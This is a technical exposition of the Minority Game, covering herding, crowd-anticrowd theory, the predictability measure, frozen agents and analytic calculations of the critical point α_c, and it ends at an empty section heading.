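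With 101 players and an average over 100 sets of endowments, the volatility curve matched that of the standard game. It had the same minimum, which became shallower as S increased. With m fixed, σ grew in proportion to N on one side of the minimum and to the square root of N on the other. On this evidence, memory length matters only because it sets the number of entries in a response mode. Because the number of made-up histories need not be a power of two, Cavagna could set α to almost any value, and he reproduced the results that Manuca and colleagues had obtained by merging histories.

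The players do need to see the same information. When Cavagna gave each player a separate made-up history, volatility equalled the coin-toss value for all values of m and S. A shared made-up history works somewhat like the shared random integer in Cigler and Faltings's channel game.

As Moro points out, the population can respond predictably to a particular history even when histories are made up at random, for example by usually crowding onto +1 when it appears. Players' scores reflect such regularities from past rounds, so Cavagna went too far in concluding that the model has no room for forecasting based on an understanding of the past. Random histories do remove the link between one winning side and the next. In Moro's simulations of 301 players with m = 2, the imbalance followed repeating patterns over time when the histories were real but not when they were random, although the typical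 size of the minority stayed the same.

#### Above the critical point

Later work showed that the two games do not match exactly. In *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*, Challet and Marsili compared them with m = 8, averaging over 200 sets of endowments. They found no difference in volatility below α_c, but above it volatility was lower with real histories.

The reason is that real histories do not all occur equally often. Each history can be followed by only two histories, depending on which side wins next. Suppose m = 2 and side −1 wins three times in four after the history −1, −1, while both sides are equally likely to win after the other three. The history −1, −1 repeats whenever −1 wins again, so in the long run it occurs in 40% of rounds and the other three in 20% each. If histories were drawn at random, each would occur in 25% of rounds.

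Above α_c, some histories make one side more likely to win, so players meet some histories often and others rarely, as if there were fewer histories. This lowers the effective α, and because volatility rises with α in this regime, it lowers volatility too. Below α_c, both sides are equally likely to win after every history, so all histories occur about equally often. Challet and Marsili add that random histories would give the right answer at every α if they were drawn with the correct frequencies. Those frequencies depend on how the players behave, so they are not known in advance.

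#### Deep in the herding regime

Larger simulations did not reproduce the agreement below α_c. Ho, Man and colleagues, in *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, simulated up to 3,232 players, averaging over 1,000 runs and measuring each for 15,000 rounds after the population had settled. When α was below about 0.2, real histories gave higher volatility than random ones, and the gap widened as the population grew. The 3,232-player population is even, but they report the same conclusions for odd populations. Hung and Liaw, in *Effective memory of the minority game*, also found substantial differences in the herding regime.

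Ho and colleagues explain the gap by the order in which histories occur. With real histories and small α, each history tends to come up twice in every 2 × 2^m rounds, and each side wins once. The gains and losses cancel, so the virtual scores return almost to a tie and players remain ready to switch. Random histories don't follow this regular pattern, so the scores drift further apart, more players stay with one mode for longer, and the swings are somewhat smaller. The earlier comparisons used only 101 players, and the differences between individual runs were large enough to hide this effect.

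The finding also means that Savit's single curve does not always hold. If α alone determined volatility, doubling both the number of players and the number of histories would leave volatility unchanged. Ho and colleagues found this with random histories, but with real histories and α below about 0.2, larger populations had higher volatility at the same α. Between 0.2 and α_c, they saw no difference between games with real and random histories. They suggested that the herding regime might consist of two phases, but left this for further tests.

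## Why too few response modes lead to herding

Below the critical point, players who learn from experience usually fill fewer winning places than players who toss coins. The learning players all see the same history and results, and when there are few possible histories relative to the number of players, many of them learn the same lesson at the same time and move to the same side. They herd because they react alike to this public information, not because they imitate each other, since they never see each other's choices.

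### The two-step cycle

Savit and colleagues explain this by following one history each time it recurs. Suppose that N is large, S is 2 and the history has just come up for the first time. No response mode has scored on it yet, so the players' choices are close to random and the imbalance A is of the order of √N. If +1 wins narrowly, every mode with +1 as its entry for this history gains a point, and every mode with −1 loses one.

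When the history comes up again, a player who holds one mode of each kind now prefers the one with +1. If we ignore points earned on other histories, a player chooses −1 only if both of his modes have −1 there, which happens with probability one quarter. So about three quarters of the players, or 76 out of 101, choose +1 and lose, and only about 25 win.

Modes that respond to this history with −1 now gain a point and those that respond with +1 lose one, cancelling the effect of the earlier result on their scores. The third appearance of the history is therefore like the first, and the fourth produces another crowd. Each history goes through this cycle separately.

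On average over the possible draws, at most three quarters of the players can join the crowd, because the other quarter hold no mode that could put them in it. The limit rises with S, the number of modes each player holds, and is seven eighths when S is 3. Manuca and colleagues consider the extreme case, where every player holds every possible mode. Everybody then joins the crowd at every second appearance of a given history, so nobody wins on those turns, and volatility is (N + 1)/2, or 51 for 101 players.

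The cycle also determines who does well. If a player's two modes agree about a history, he always takes the same side after it and wins half the time, since each side wins once per cycle. If they disagree, he wins about half of the history's odd-numbered appearances and, when the crowd is at its largest, none of the even-numbered ones. In simulations of the herding regime, Manuca and colleagues found that the richest players were those whose two modes were most alike, regardless of what the other players held; these players did better because they were less able to react.

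Each side wins once per cycle, so the two sides' wins after any given history never differ by more than one, a more even split than coin tosses would produce. The history therefore has no predictive value for the players. *Mesoscopic approach to minority games in herd regime* (Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki, 2011) points out that a predictable pattern can still exist. Someone who remembered which side won the last time this history came up, and whether that was an odd or even appearance, could often predict the next winner, but a response mode cannot use that information.

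### How other histories dilute the crowd

Crowds are usually smaller than three quarters of the players because a mode's score adds up its results across all histories. A mode that gained on the current history may have lost as much on another.

The smallest game, with m = 1, shows this. It has two histories and four response modes: always choose −1, repeat the last winning side, choose the last losing side, and always choose +1. Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki worked out every combination of history and scores that can occur when the population is large. One possible sequence follows, with the scores before each round.

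| Round | History | Appearance | Always −1 | Repeat winner | Choose loser | Always +1 | Share choosing +1 | Winning side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 1/2 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | first | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | about 1/2 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | second | −2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 11/16 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | second | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 3/4 | −1 |

After round 4, all the scores are back to zero and the history is −1, as at the start. The crowd reaches the full three quarters in round 4. It is smaller in round 3 because players who hold both "repeat winner" and "choose loser" toss a coin. "Repeat winner" lost in round 1 and gained in round 2, so the two modes are tied.

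The same reasoning works for any memory length. Half the players have modes that disagree about the current history. At its second appearance, the mode that would have won last time has a lead of two points from that result. Every other history that has come up an odd number of times adds two points to the lead, takes two away or leaves it unchanged, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Histories that have come up an even number of times have no effect, because their gains and losses have cancelled. If j histories are at an odd count, including the current one, the average imbalance as a share of the population is

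|A|/N = C(2j, j) / 4^j.

In *The Full Strategy Minority Game*, Acosta, Caridi and colleagues (2011) derived this result, with a small correction, for a population with exactly one player for every possible pair of modes (32,896 players when m = 3). They also proved that the two-step cycle never fails in such a population, because at every even-numbered appearance the crowd is large enough to lose however the players with tied scores toss their coins.

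| Histories at an odd count (j) | Average imbalance as a share of N | Share of players in the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 75.0% |
| 2 | 0.375 | 68.8% |
| 4 | 0.273 | 63.7% |
| 8 | 0.196 | 59.8% |
| 16 | 0.140 | 57.0% |
| 32 | 0.099 | 55.0% |

In a large population, even a 55% majority is much worse than chance. With 10,001 players, it puts about 1,000 more players on one side than the other, whereas coin-tossing typically produces a difference of about 80.

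### From crowds to the volatility curve

We can calculate the volatility from these crowd sizes. In half of the rounds, the current history is making an odd-numbered appearance (its first, third and so on), and the mean of A² is about N, as it would be if players tossed coins. In the other half, the appearance is even-numbered and the mean of A² is about N + N²e², where e is the average imbalance as a share of N.

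Suppose that histories are drawn at random, as in Cavagna's version of the game. About half of them are then at an odd count at any time, so j is about 2^m/2. For large j, C(2j, j)/4^j is close to 1/√(πj), which makes e² about 2/(π·2^m). Averaging over the two halves and dividing by N gives

σ²/N ≈ 1 + N/(π·2^m) = 1 + 1/(πα).

So when α is small, halving it roughly doubles the volatility. For 101 players with m = 3, the formula gives a volatility of 5. The formula somewhat overestimates volatility when there are very few histories, because the approximation for large j is then poor. Manuca and colleagues had earlier found the same form with 4/(3π) in place of 1/π. The factors differ because their normal approximation gives scores a variance of 3/8 per history, while the distribution it replaces has a variance of 1/2.

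The slope of −1 that Savit and colleagues found at small α fits this formula, but other mechanisms might produce the same slope. They ran a more direct test by separating the odd-numbered appearances of each history from the even-numbered ones. For every history, the standard deviation of the number of players on one side was of order √N at odd appearances and of order N at even ones. Manuca and colleagues measured how often an even appearance reversed the result of the odd one before it. With 101 players, it did so almost every time at small m and about 70% of the time at m = 5, just below the critical point.

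For the m = 1 game, the theory predicts average imbalances of zero in half of all rounds, 3N/8 in a quarter and N/2 in a quarter. Wawrzyniak and Wislicki (2009), in *Phenomenology of Minority Games in Efficient Regime*, simulated 401 players and found that A clustered around zero, plus or minus 3N/8, and plus or minus N/2, as predicted. Combining these imbalances with their frequencies, about 153 of the 401 players win in an average round, compared with about 192 under coin-tossing.

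#### Why the 1/α law is only approximate

The number of histories at an odd count depends on the order in which they appear. If they appear in a fixed rotation, j falls from 2^m to 1 during every second pass, so the last few histories in the pass produce crowds close to the limit. Acosta and colleagues show that the term 1/(πα) then becomes (ln 2^m + 0.58)/(2πα), and simulations agreed with the more exact sum that this expression approximates. At m = 5 the new term is twice the old one, and it keeps growing with m even if α stays the same.

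Real histories are neither random nor in strict rotation. In simulations of 4,001 players, Acosta and colleagues could distinguish the volatility under real histories from the volatility under random ones at m = 4 to m = 9, but not at m = 2 or m = 3. This helps explain why Ho and colleagues found that, deep in the herding regime, larger populations have higher volatility at the same α.

The draw of response modes is also one reason why runs in the herding regime differ so much. On a history's odd-numbered appearances, the split is only roughly even, and it leans towards whichever side the players' modes happen to favour. Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki found that this lean still matters in large populations. It changes which sequences of histories occur, and some sequences are more wasteful. With m = 1, for instance, a history that comes up twice in a row, starting from level scores, always puts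 three quarters of the players on the same side.

The cycle weakens as memory lengthens, because more histories occur between two appearances of the same one. Manuca and colleagues estimate that about N/√(2^m) players still react to the last result, while chance fluctuations involve about √N players. The reaction outweighs chance only if α is below about 1. This estimate of the critical point has the right order of magnitude but is about three times too high.

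### Crowds and anticrowds

Neil Johnson, Michael Hart, Pak Ming Hui and their colleagues studied herding by counting how many players use each response mode at a given moment. Players who use the same mode form a crowd. Those who use the opposite mode, the table with every entry reversed, form an "anticrowd" (Johnson, Hart and Hui, 1998, *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market*). The two groups always choose different sides, so their choices cancel except for the difference in their numbers.

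Hart, Jefferies and colleagues, in *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*, turn this into a formula. If n_R players use mode R and n_R̄ use its opposite, then

σ² = Σ (n_R − n_R̄)²,

where the sum includes each pair of opposites once. (Their own version has a factor of 1/4, because they count the players on one side.)

Rounds 2 and 4 of the m = 1 example show how the formula works. The scores are the same in both rounds, so each strategy has the same number of users in both. With about 400 players, 150 use "always +1", 150 use "choose loser", and 50 use each of their opposites, "always −1" and "repeat winner". Each popular strategy has 100 more users than its opposite, so the formula gives 100² + 100² = 20,000. The two large crowds choose different sides in round 2, so A is about zero, but they choose the same side in round 4, so A is about 200 and A² is about 40,000. The average of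 A² over the two rounds is about 20,000, matching the formula, and dividing by 400 gives a volatility of about 50.

If each mode had as many users as its opposite, the volatility would be close to zero. If every player used a different mode and nobody used the opposites, the N differences would each be 1, and the volatility would be 1, as with coin-tossing. Herding therefore requires crowds much larger than their anticrowds.

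### Why the scale is 2^m

The formula works because modes from different pairs are uncorrelated, meaning that they give the same choice after exactly half of the histories. Their crowds are as likely to reinforce each other as to cancel, so on average only the squared differences within pairs remain.

Most pairs of response modes are neither opposite nor uncorrelated. With m = 5, two tables may differ in only one of their 32 entries, so players who use them behave alike after the other 31 histories and effectively belong to the same crowd. Kets explains that two modes produce distinctly different behaviour only if they are opposite or uncorrelated. To count the distinct ways of behaving, we therefore need the largest set of modes in which every pair is opposite or uncorrelated.

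That set has 2·2^m members. Response modes can be pictured as arrows in a space with one dimension for each of the 2^m histories. Uncorrelated modes are arrows at right angles to each other, and there can be only as many of these as the space has dimensions. Adding the opposite of each arrow doubles the number. With m = 2, one such set contains 8 of the 16 possible modes: "always +1", "repeat the last winner", "repeat the winner before last", "choose +1 if the last two winners were the same", and the opposites of these four.

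With m = 5, this reduced set contains only 64 of the billions of response modes. Hart and colleagues report that volatility hardly changes if players draw from the reduced set instead of all possible modes. If 101 players draw two modes each, they hold 202 in total. At m = 2, each of the 8 distinct modes is held about 25 times on average. At m = 5 the average is about three, and at m = 10 most of the 2,048 distinct modes are held by nobody. Whether crowds can form thus depends on how 2^m compares with N, which α measures.

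Counting users is another way to derive the 1/α law. Everybody who holds the mode with the highest score uses it, whereas only players who drew the lowest-scoring mode twice use that one. Since a mode gains whenever its opposite loses, the best mode is the opposite of the worst, the second best is the opposite of the second worst, and so on. With m = 2 and 101 players, the expected numbers are as follows.

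| Pair of opposites | Users of the better mode | Users of the worse mode | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 23.7 | 1.6 | 22.1 |
| 2nd and 7th | 20.5 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| 3rd and 6th | 17.4 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| 4th and 5th | 14.2 | 11.0 | 3.2 |

The squared differences add up to about 837, which gives a volatility of 8.3. For general m the result is close to 1/(3α), and the two-step argument gave 1/(πα) plus the coin-toss value of 1. The coefficients 1/3 and 1/π differ by about 5%, even though one calculation follows the scores over time and the other counts users at a single moment.

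### Where the crowd theory works and where it fails

Hart and colleagues treat 1/(3α) as an upper estimate for small m. If the opposite of a popular mode were equally likely to have any popularity rank, volatility would be half as large, 1/(6α). In simulations of 101 players, individual runs tended to fall between the two estimates. The fuller theory gave values near the top of the range at m = 2, which they attribute to its ignoring tied scores. Ties are common in the herding regime because the two-step cycle keeps bringing scores back to the same level. When players were allowed to break ties by coin toss, the theory's values moved close to the middle of the range.

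The theory explains why herding fades at longer memories. At m = 2, the mode opposite the most popular one is usually the least popular, so hardly anyone offsets the largest crowd. At m = 5, the opposite mode tends to be popular too, so its players cancel much of the crowd's effect.

Hart and colleagues report that their formula agrees very well with simulated volatility at all memory lengths, for S = 2, 3 and 4. But they took the number of users of each mode from the simulation, so the comparison shows only that the formula correctly converts those numbers into volatility, not that the theory can predict them. *Crowd-anticrowd model of the Minority Game*, an earlier version of the paper, does compare the predicted number of users at each popularity rank with simulations, and the agreement is good. However, its calculation of volatility across the whole range still relies on simulations for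 the popularity of each mode's opposite.

The theory also explains little about timing. It treats each pair's contribution to A as a separate random walk, whereas in the herding regime the imbalance tends to repeat after 2·2^m rounds. Wawrzyniak and Wislicki accept the theory's account of the large swings but argue that it fails to explain this periodicity. To explain it, they argue, one has to follow the scores and histories from round to round.

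Replacing all possible modes with a reduced set of 2·2^m distinct ones is a good approximation for the standard game, but it can mislead when the learning rule changes. In *Playing The Hypothesis Testing Minority Game In The Maximal Reduced Strategy Space*, Chau, Chan and Chow (2007) studied players who keep their current mode until the evidence against it is strong enough, which slows learning. When these players were very reluctant to switch and α was below about 0.1, they coordinated noticeably worse with the reduced set than with the full one. Chau and colleagues attribute this mainly to players finding it much easier to keep their current mode when the modes come from the reduced set.

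## Locating the critical point and explaining coordination above it

The crowd theory explains why volatility is high when α is small, but it shows only roughly where herding ends. To locate the critical point exactly, physicists studied not the size of the imbalance but its predictability, meaning how well the history predicts the next winning side. Players who learn from their scores unintentionally remove predictable patterns, and the critical point is where they have just enough freedom to remove them all.

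### How well the history predicts the winner

In games with 101 players, Savit and colleagues recorded how often each side won after each possible history. The two sides won equally often after each of the 16 histories at m = 4 and each of the 32 at m = 5, even though volatility at m = 5 is already below the coin-toss value. From m = 6 upwards, one side won more often after some histories and the other side after others. Yeung and Zhang found the same change between m = 5 and m = 6 under the linear payoff.

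Individual win rates changed at the same point. If both sides are equally likely to win after every history, a player who always uses the same strategy wins half the time at best, but one who switches strategies at the right moments could in principle do better. Savit and colleagues found that no player won significantly more than half of the rounds when m was below 6, but some did when m was 6 or higher.

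The predictability H turns these frequencies into a single number:

H = the average over all histories of (the average A after that history)².

Squaring keeps opposite biases from cancelling. Suppose m = 1 and A averages +3 after one history and −3 after the other. The overall average is zero, but H is 9, and anyone who knows the history can usually pick the winning side.

H is also one part of σ². After any given history, the mean of A² equals the square of the average A plus the variance of A around that average. Averaged over histories, the squared average is H, and the variance is the fluctuation that agents cannot predict from the history. So σ² can be large even when H is zero, as happens in the herding regime.

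In Yeung and Zhang's simulations, H/N was close to zero at small α and began to rise at about α = 0.34. Challet and Marsili, in *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game*, found the same threshold for m = 5, 6 and 7, using a similar measure based on which side won. This threshold is much better evidence of a sharp transition than the dip in the volatility curve.

### What learning reduces

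The threshold comes from the learning rule. This is easiest to derive with S = 2, the linear payoff and histories drawn at random.

Let x_i be the share of rounds in which player i uses his mode a, minus the share in which he uses mode b. It is +1 if he always uses a, −1 if he always uses b, and 0 if he uses them equally. For a given history, let ω_i be half the sum of his two modes' entries and ξ_i half their difference. If the modes agree, ξ_i is zero and he always chooses ω_i. If they disagree, ω_i is zero and his choice depends on the mode he uses. His average choice is therefore ω_i + x_i·ξ_i, and adding over all players gives

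average A after a history = Σ (ω_i + x_i·ξ_i).

Each time this history comes up, the lead of mode a over mode b changes by −2ξ_i·A/N. Over a long stretch of play every history comes up many times, so the lead changes per round by

−(2/N) × the average over histories of (ξ_i × average A).

Now suppose player i used mode a slightly more often. The average A after each history would change in proportion to ξ_i, and differentiating H gives

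∂H/∂x_i = 2 × the average over histories of (ξ_i × average A).

The two expressions match, apart from the factor −1/N. If using mode a more would raise H, mode a's score falls relative to mode b's, and the player uses it less. Each player looks only at his own scores, but together they move towards lower H. For example, if side +1 is usually too crowded after some history, modes that choose −1 after that history gain points, players move to −1, and the bias shrinks.

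Challet, Marsili and Zecchina derived this result for S = 2 in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, and Marsili and colleagues extended it to any S. Both papers assume that a player's probability of using a mode rises smoothly with the mode's score. Under the standard rule, players always use the mode with the highest score, and H need not fall at every step. Galla and De Martino (2007) note in *On the transition to efficiency in Minority Games* that the players still end up where H is lowest.

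Learning does not reduce σ² in the same way. If players switch between their modes independently of each other, then

σ² = H + Σ (average of ξ_i²)·(1 − x_i²).

A player's two modes disagree after about half of the histories, so the average of ξ_i² is about 1/2. The slope of σ² with respect to x_i is then ∂H/∂x_i − x_i. Scores respond only to the first term because players ignore their own impact on A. The second term would push a player who already prefers one mode to use it all the time. Without it, players can remove everything predictable about A and still leave it fluctuating.

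Reducing H does help the population. At the start, all scores are tied and every x_i is zero. H/N is about 1/2, because after any history about half the players have two modes that agree, and their fixed choices rarely balance. Random switching by the other half adds another 1/2, making the total 1, the same as if every player tossed a coin. Coordination begins when the players who can switch start to offset the imbalance left by those who cannot.

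Challet and Marsili tested whether players coordinate by offsetting an imbalance created by fixed responses. They gave every player two strategies that prescribe opposite choices for every history, so nobody had a fixed response and there was no imbalance to offset. Volatility did not fall below the coin-toss value at any α.

### Counting conditions and players

For H to be zero, A must average zero after every history. That makes 2^m conditions, and with S = 2 each player has one number, x_i, to adjust. The five-player example with m = 2 is small enough to write out in full:

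After −1, −1: 1 + x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₅ = 0

After −1, +1: x₃ − x₄ − x₅ = 0

After +1, −1: 1 − x₂ − x₄ = 0

After +1, +1: −x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ + x₅ = 0

The 1 in the first line comes from player 4, whose modes both have +1 there. One solution is x₁ = −0.5, x₂ = 0.5, x₃ = 0.75, x₄ = 0.5 and x₅ = 0.25, so player 3 uses mode a in seven rounds out of eight. There are other solutions because there are five numbers and only four conditions, and x₄ can take any value from 1/3 to 2/3 if the others adjust. But if two of the players each stuck to one mode, the three remaining numbers would have to satisfy four conditions, which is normally impossible.

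Many players do end up always using the same mode. They are called frozen players, and if φ is their share of the population, (1 − φ)N players can still adjust. They face 2^m = αN conditions, so H can be zero only if α is no larger than 1 − φ. The transition therefore comes where

α_c = 1 − φ(α_c).

The transition is at an α of about 0.34 because about 66% of players are frozen at the critical point. If none were frozen, it would be at α = 1. The count is reliable only in large populations. In the five-player game, the particular modes the players drew can make H zero even though α is 0.8, far above 0.34.

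The argument also requires players to score their strategies against the same A. Galla and De Martino examined games in which players use different versions of A, for example because each has his own idea of how full is too full. If every player's version is different, H stays above zero at every α. If a fixed share of players, however small, use the same A, the transition returns at a lower value of α.

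### Why players freeze

A mode's score suffers when its owner uses it, because his choice adds to the crowd on the side he joins. For player i, let f_i be the average over histories of ξ_i times the other players' average imbalance. The lead of mode a over mode b then changes per round by

−(2/N)·(f_i + x_i/2).

The term x_i/2 is the player's own contribution. If f_i lies between −1/2 and 1/2, he settles at x_i = −2f_i, where both modes gain points at the same rate and he keeps switching. If f_i is outside that range, one mode gains points faster than the other even when he uses it in every round, so its lead grows without limit and he is frozen.

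Challet and Marsili describe a frozen player as having a good mode and a bad one, while an unfrozen player has two modes that each look better when he is not using them. They report that frozen players earn more on average than unfrozen players.

In their simulations, the frozen share rose as α fell towards the critical point and then appeared to drop suddenly to zero. This fits the theory, because when H is zero no history favours either side, so neither mode can build up a lasting lead. *Diversity of scales makes an advantage* (2014), a study of a generalised game, also reports that α_c is about 0.3374 in the standard version and that the frozen share peaks there.

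Freezing depends on scores that never fade. *Minority games with finite score memory* describes a version where players may sit out. Frozen players seemed to disappear there once old results gradually lost weight, although H changed smoothly. When scores fade, no lead can grow without limit, so a player always has some chance of switching back.

### Two ways to calculate the critical point

The counting argument gives α_c only if φ is known. Physicists have calculated both by two methods, which they originally developed for disordered magnets.

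The replica method, which Challet and colleagues used, treats H as an energy and looks for its lowest value. Define

Z = the integral of e^(−βH) over all possible values of the x_i.

When β is very large, only the states with the lowest H contribute, so the minimum of H is −(1/β)·ln Z. The difficulty is that H depends on which modes the players drew, and the logarithm is hard to average over all possible draws. The replica trick replaces it with a power:

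average of ln Z = the limit of (average of Zⁿ − 1)/n as n goes to 0.

For a whole number n, Zⁿ describes n copies of the population with the same modes, and its average is much easier to calculate. One then extends the result to n = 0. The simplest assumption for this step, that all the copies behave alike, is sound here because H is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys. In other systems, the step can go badly wrong.

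The method gives α_c = 0.33740 and the susceptibility χ, which measures how strongly the players' behaviour responds to a small disturbance. As α falls towards α_c, χ grows as 1/(α − α_c) and H falls to zero as (α − α_c)². Below α_c, many combinations of x_i make H zero, and the players' starting scores determine which one they reach.

Heimel and Coolen, in *Generating Functional Analysis of the Dynamics of the Batch Minority Game*, followed the learning process directly, without needing a quantity that players minimise. They studied a "batch" version in which players update their preferences only after many rounds. After averaging over all possible draws of modes, they showed that a very large population can be described by one representative player. The lead of one of his modes over the other changes because his own past choices count against the mode he has been using and because the rest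 of the population acts as random noise. That noise depends on how this player typically behaves, so the noise and his behaviour have to be solved for together.

Over a long period only the average noise matters. He freezes if it is strong enough to outweigh the effect of his own choices. If c is the average of x_i² over the population, the resulting equations can be written as

v = √(α / (2(1 + c)))

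φ = 1 − erf(v)

c = 1 − (1 − 1/(2v²))·erf(v) − e^(−v²)/(v√π)

χ = (1 − φ)/(α − (1 − φ)).

Here erf(v) is the probability that a normally distributed variable lies within v√2 standard deviations of its mean. The last equation gives the same condition as the counting argument, because χ becomes infinite when α equals 1 − φ. Heimel and Coolen obtained the same α_c as the replica calculation, and their simulations of 4,000 players agreed closely with the predicted c and φ above α_c.

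#### Solving the equations for 101 players

With 101 players and m = 6, α is 64/101, or 0.634. The easiest way to solve the equations is to guess v, calculate c from the third equation and check whether 2v²(1 + c) equals α.

A first guess of v = 0.4 gives c = 0.708 and α = 0.547, which is too low. Raising v to 0.4335 gives erf(v) = 0.460 and c = 0.686, so α = 2 × 0.188 × 1.686 = 0.634, as required. The frozen share is 1 − 0.460, or 54%, and χ is 0.460/(0.634 − 0.460), or about 2.65.

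The critical point itself requires erf(v) = α. That happens at v = 0.3085, where c is 0.772 and α is 0.3374.

### Reading the coordinated regime

Marsili and colleagues divide volatility into two parts:

σ²/N = H/N + 1 − G.

G measures how consistently players use the same mode. Each player uses each of his modes in some share of the rounds, and G is the sum of the squares of these shares, averaged over all players. It is 1 if every player is frozen and 1/S if every player uses all his modes equally. With S = 2, G is (1 + c)/2. The term 1 − G is therefore the fluctuation that comes from players switching between modes, while H/N, which equals G/(1 + χ)², is the predictable part.

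In the example, G is 0.843 and H/N is 0.843/3.65², or 0.063. Volatility is 0.063 + 0.157, or 0.22, which means about 48.6 winners per round, compared with 46.5 under coin-tossing. The table gives the same calculation for longer memories and for the critical point. The equations hold for very large populations and random histories, so the values for 101 players are approximate.

| Memory, with 101 players | α | Frozen players | H/N | 1 − G | Volatility |
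|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (critical point) | 0.337 | 66% | 0 | 0.114 | 0.11 |
| m = 6 | 0.634 | 54% | 0.063 | 0.157 | 0.22 |
| m = 7 | 1.27 | 37% | 0.195 | 0.222 | 0.42 |
| m = 8 | 2.53 | 18% | 0.317 | 0.305 | 0.62 |
| m = 9 | 5.07 | 4% | 0.402 | 0.388 | 0.79 |
| m = 10 | 10.1 | under 1% | 0.451 | 0.446 | 0.90 |

Both parts shrink as α falls from the bottom of the table to the top. H falls because there are more players per history to offset its bias. 1 − G falls because more players settle on one mode and stop adding noise. At the critical point nothing predictable is left, and the remaining volatility comes entirely from the players who still switch.

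The improvement does not continue below α_c, because H is already zero and players no longer have a score-based reason to settle on one mode. With S = 2, 1 − G cannot exceed 1/2, so if players still switched independently, volatility could not exceed 1/2. The much higher volatility in the herding regime must come from players switching together, as they do in the two-step cycle.

The sequence of winning sides also differs between the two regimes. Challet and Marsili found that at α = 0.5, the side that had won after a given history tended to win again when that history recurred, the opposite of what happens in the two-step cycle.

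#### How exact is the volatility?

The critical value is better established than the volatilities in the table. Galla, Coolen and Sherrington (2003), in *Dynamics of a spherical minority game*, describe the formulas for α_c as exact but the volatility of the standard game as known only approximately. The division into H/N and 1 − G assumes that players switch independently. Marsili and Challet argue that this assumption holds above α_c, and Marsili and colleagues report that simulations of 101 players confirm the results.

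Heimel and Coolen use a different approximation for the batch game, with (1 + φ)/(2(1 + χ)²) as the first part and (1 − φ)/2 as the second. At α = 0.634 it gives 0.29 instead of 0.22. It also agreed well with simulations, but those were of the batch game. For 101 players, the difference is about a quarter of a winner per round.

### Why long memories bring players back to chance

When α is large, a player has too little control over his behaviour to exploit what he sees. He can adjust only one number, x_i, which changes his response to about half of all histories at once. For example, with 101 players and m = 10, there are 1,024 histories, and his modes disagree after about 512 of them. If mode a is better than mode b after 265 of these and worse after 247, its overall advantage is slight.

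The size of f_i shows the same thing. If the other players choose at random, it has a standard deviation of 1/(2√α), which is about 0.16 at m = 10. Freezing requires a value beyond 1/2, more than three standard deviations away. Nearly everybody therefore keeps switching, with x_i typically around 1/√α. Players who use their two modes almost equally behave much like coin-tossers, and for large α the equations give

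σ²/N ≈ 1 − 1/α.

The two parts of volatility are then almost equal, at about 1/2 each. Their sum is close to the coin-toss value of 1, but H is zero when players toss coins and at its maximum here. The winning side is often predictable, and someone who could choose a separate response to every history would do very well, but players limited to two ready-made tables cannot choose this way.

### Why everyone wants more response modes

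This gives players a reason to want more response modes, since a larger collection is more likely to contain one that suits the existing biases. For 101 players and m = 6, the equations give an H of about 6.4, and a randomly drawn mode gains or loses about 0.32 per round from the biases. Under the linear payoff, a newcomer who tosses coins would earn −1 per round on average, because his own choice adds to the crowd on the side he picks. If he drew two modes and always used the better one, he would earn about −0.82 on average, and with three or four modes about −0.73 or −0.67. With a mode that fitted every bias, he would earn about +1.

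But the biases exist only because the other players are too limited to remove them. With S modes, each player has S − 1 numbers to adjust instead of one, so the same population can satisfy more conditions. Marsili and colleagues found that the critical point moves accordingly:

α_c ≈ S/2 − 0.6626.

The critical value α_c is 0.34 for two modes, 0.84 for three and 1.34 for four. The formula fits their numerical solutions very closely, but they could not prove it exact. *Generating functional analysis of batch minority games with arbitrary strategy numbers* extends Heimel and Coolen's method to any S. The counting argument also applies to any S. At the critical point, the average number of modes a player uses is 1 + α_c, or 1.34 when he holds two and 1.84 when he holds three.

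With 101 players and m = 6, α is 0.634, which is above the critical point for two modes but below it for three, so the population moves into the herding regime if every player acquires a third mode. At m = 7, the population stays above the critical point with three modes but falls below it with four. Marsili and colleagues found that extra modes reduce volatility slightly as long as the population stays above the critical point, and increase it once the population falls below. They compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource by each taking a little more, and Challet and Marsili make the same comparison.

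The comparison holds only until H reaches zero. After that, there is no bias left for another mode of the same memory length to exploit, so this incentive disappears. It may even reverse, since Manuca and colleagues found that the most successful players in the herding regime were those whose modes were most alike. The argument explains why self-interested players would acquire modes until they reached the critical point, but not why they would go far beyond it.

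## Why learning players stop short of a pure equilibrium

At the critical point, learning players have removed everything predictable about A, but they still do worse than they could. With 101 players, volatility there is about 0.11, compared with 1/101, or about 0.01, at a pure equilibrium. As a result, about 49 players win each round instead of 50. Marsili and colleagues traced much of the shortfall to the scoring rule, under which players score an unused response mode as if switching to it would have left A unchanged. The rest comes from having only a few modes to choose from.

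### How unused modes gain undeserved points

Kets illustrates the error with a one-vote majority. Suppose 51 of 101 players choose −1 and 50 choose +1, so A is −1 and side +1 wins. One of the losers has an unused mode whose entry is +1. Under the linear payoff, standard scoring gives −1 to the mode he used and +1 to the other. But if he had used the other mode, 51 players would have been on side +1 and he would have lost again, so both modes should have scored −1.

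Under the linear payoff, the same error occurs whatever the size of the majority. A player who changes sides moves A by two towards the side he joins, so he would always earn two points less than the standard score suggests. For example, a winner in the same round whose unused mode has −1 gives that mode a score of −1, although joining the other 51 players would have earned him −3. A player's two modes disagree after about half of the histories, so a mode gains one undeserved point, on average, for every round in which he leaves it unused. (These points are payoffs before the division by N in the scoring rule, which affects all modes equally.)

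The error keeps players switching when they would do better to stay. Suppose that mode b would earn a player 0.5 points per round more than mode a. If he always used b, mode a would gain one undeserved point per round and appear better by 0.5, so he would go back to it. The scores balance when he uses b in three quarters of the rounds. Mode a then gains 0.75 undeserved points per round and mode b gains 0.25, and the difference cancels b's real advantage. He uses the worse mode a quarter of the time, which loses him 0.125 points per round on average, and his switching adds to the fluctuations in A.

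### Why the error survives in large populations

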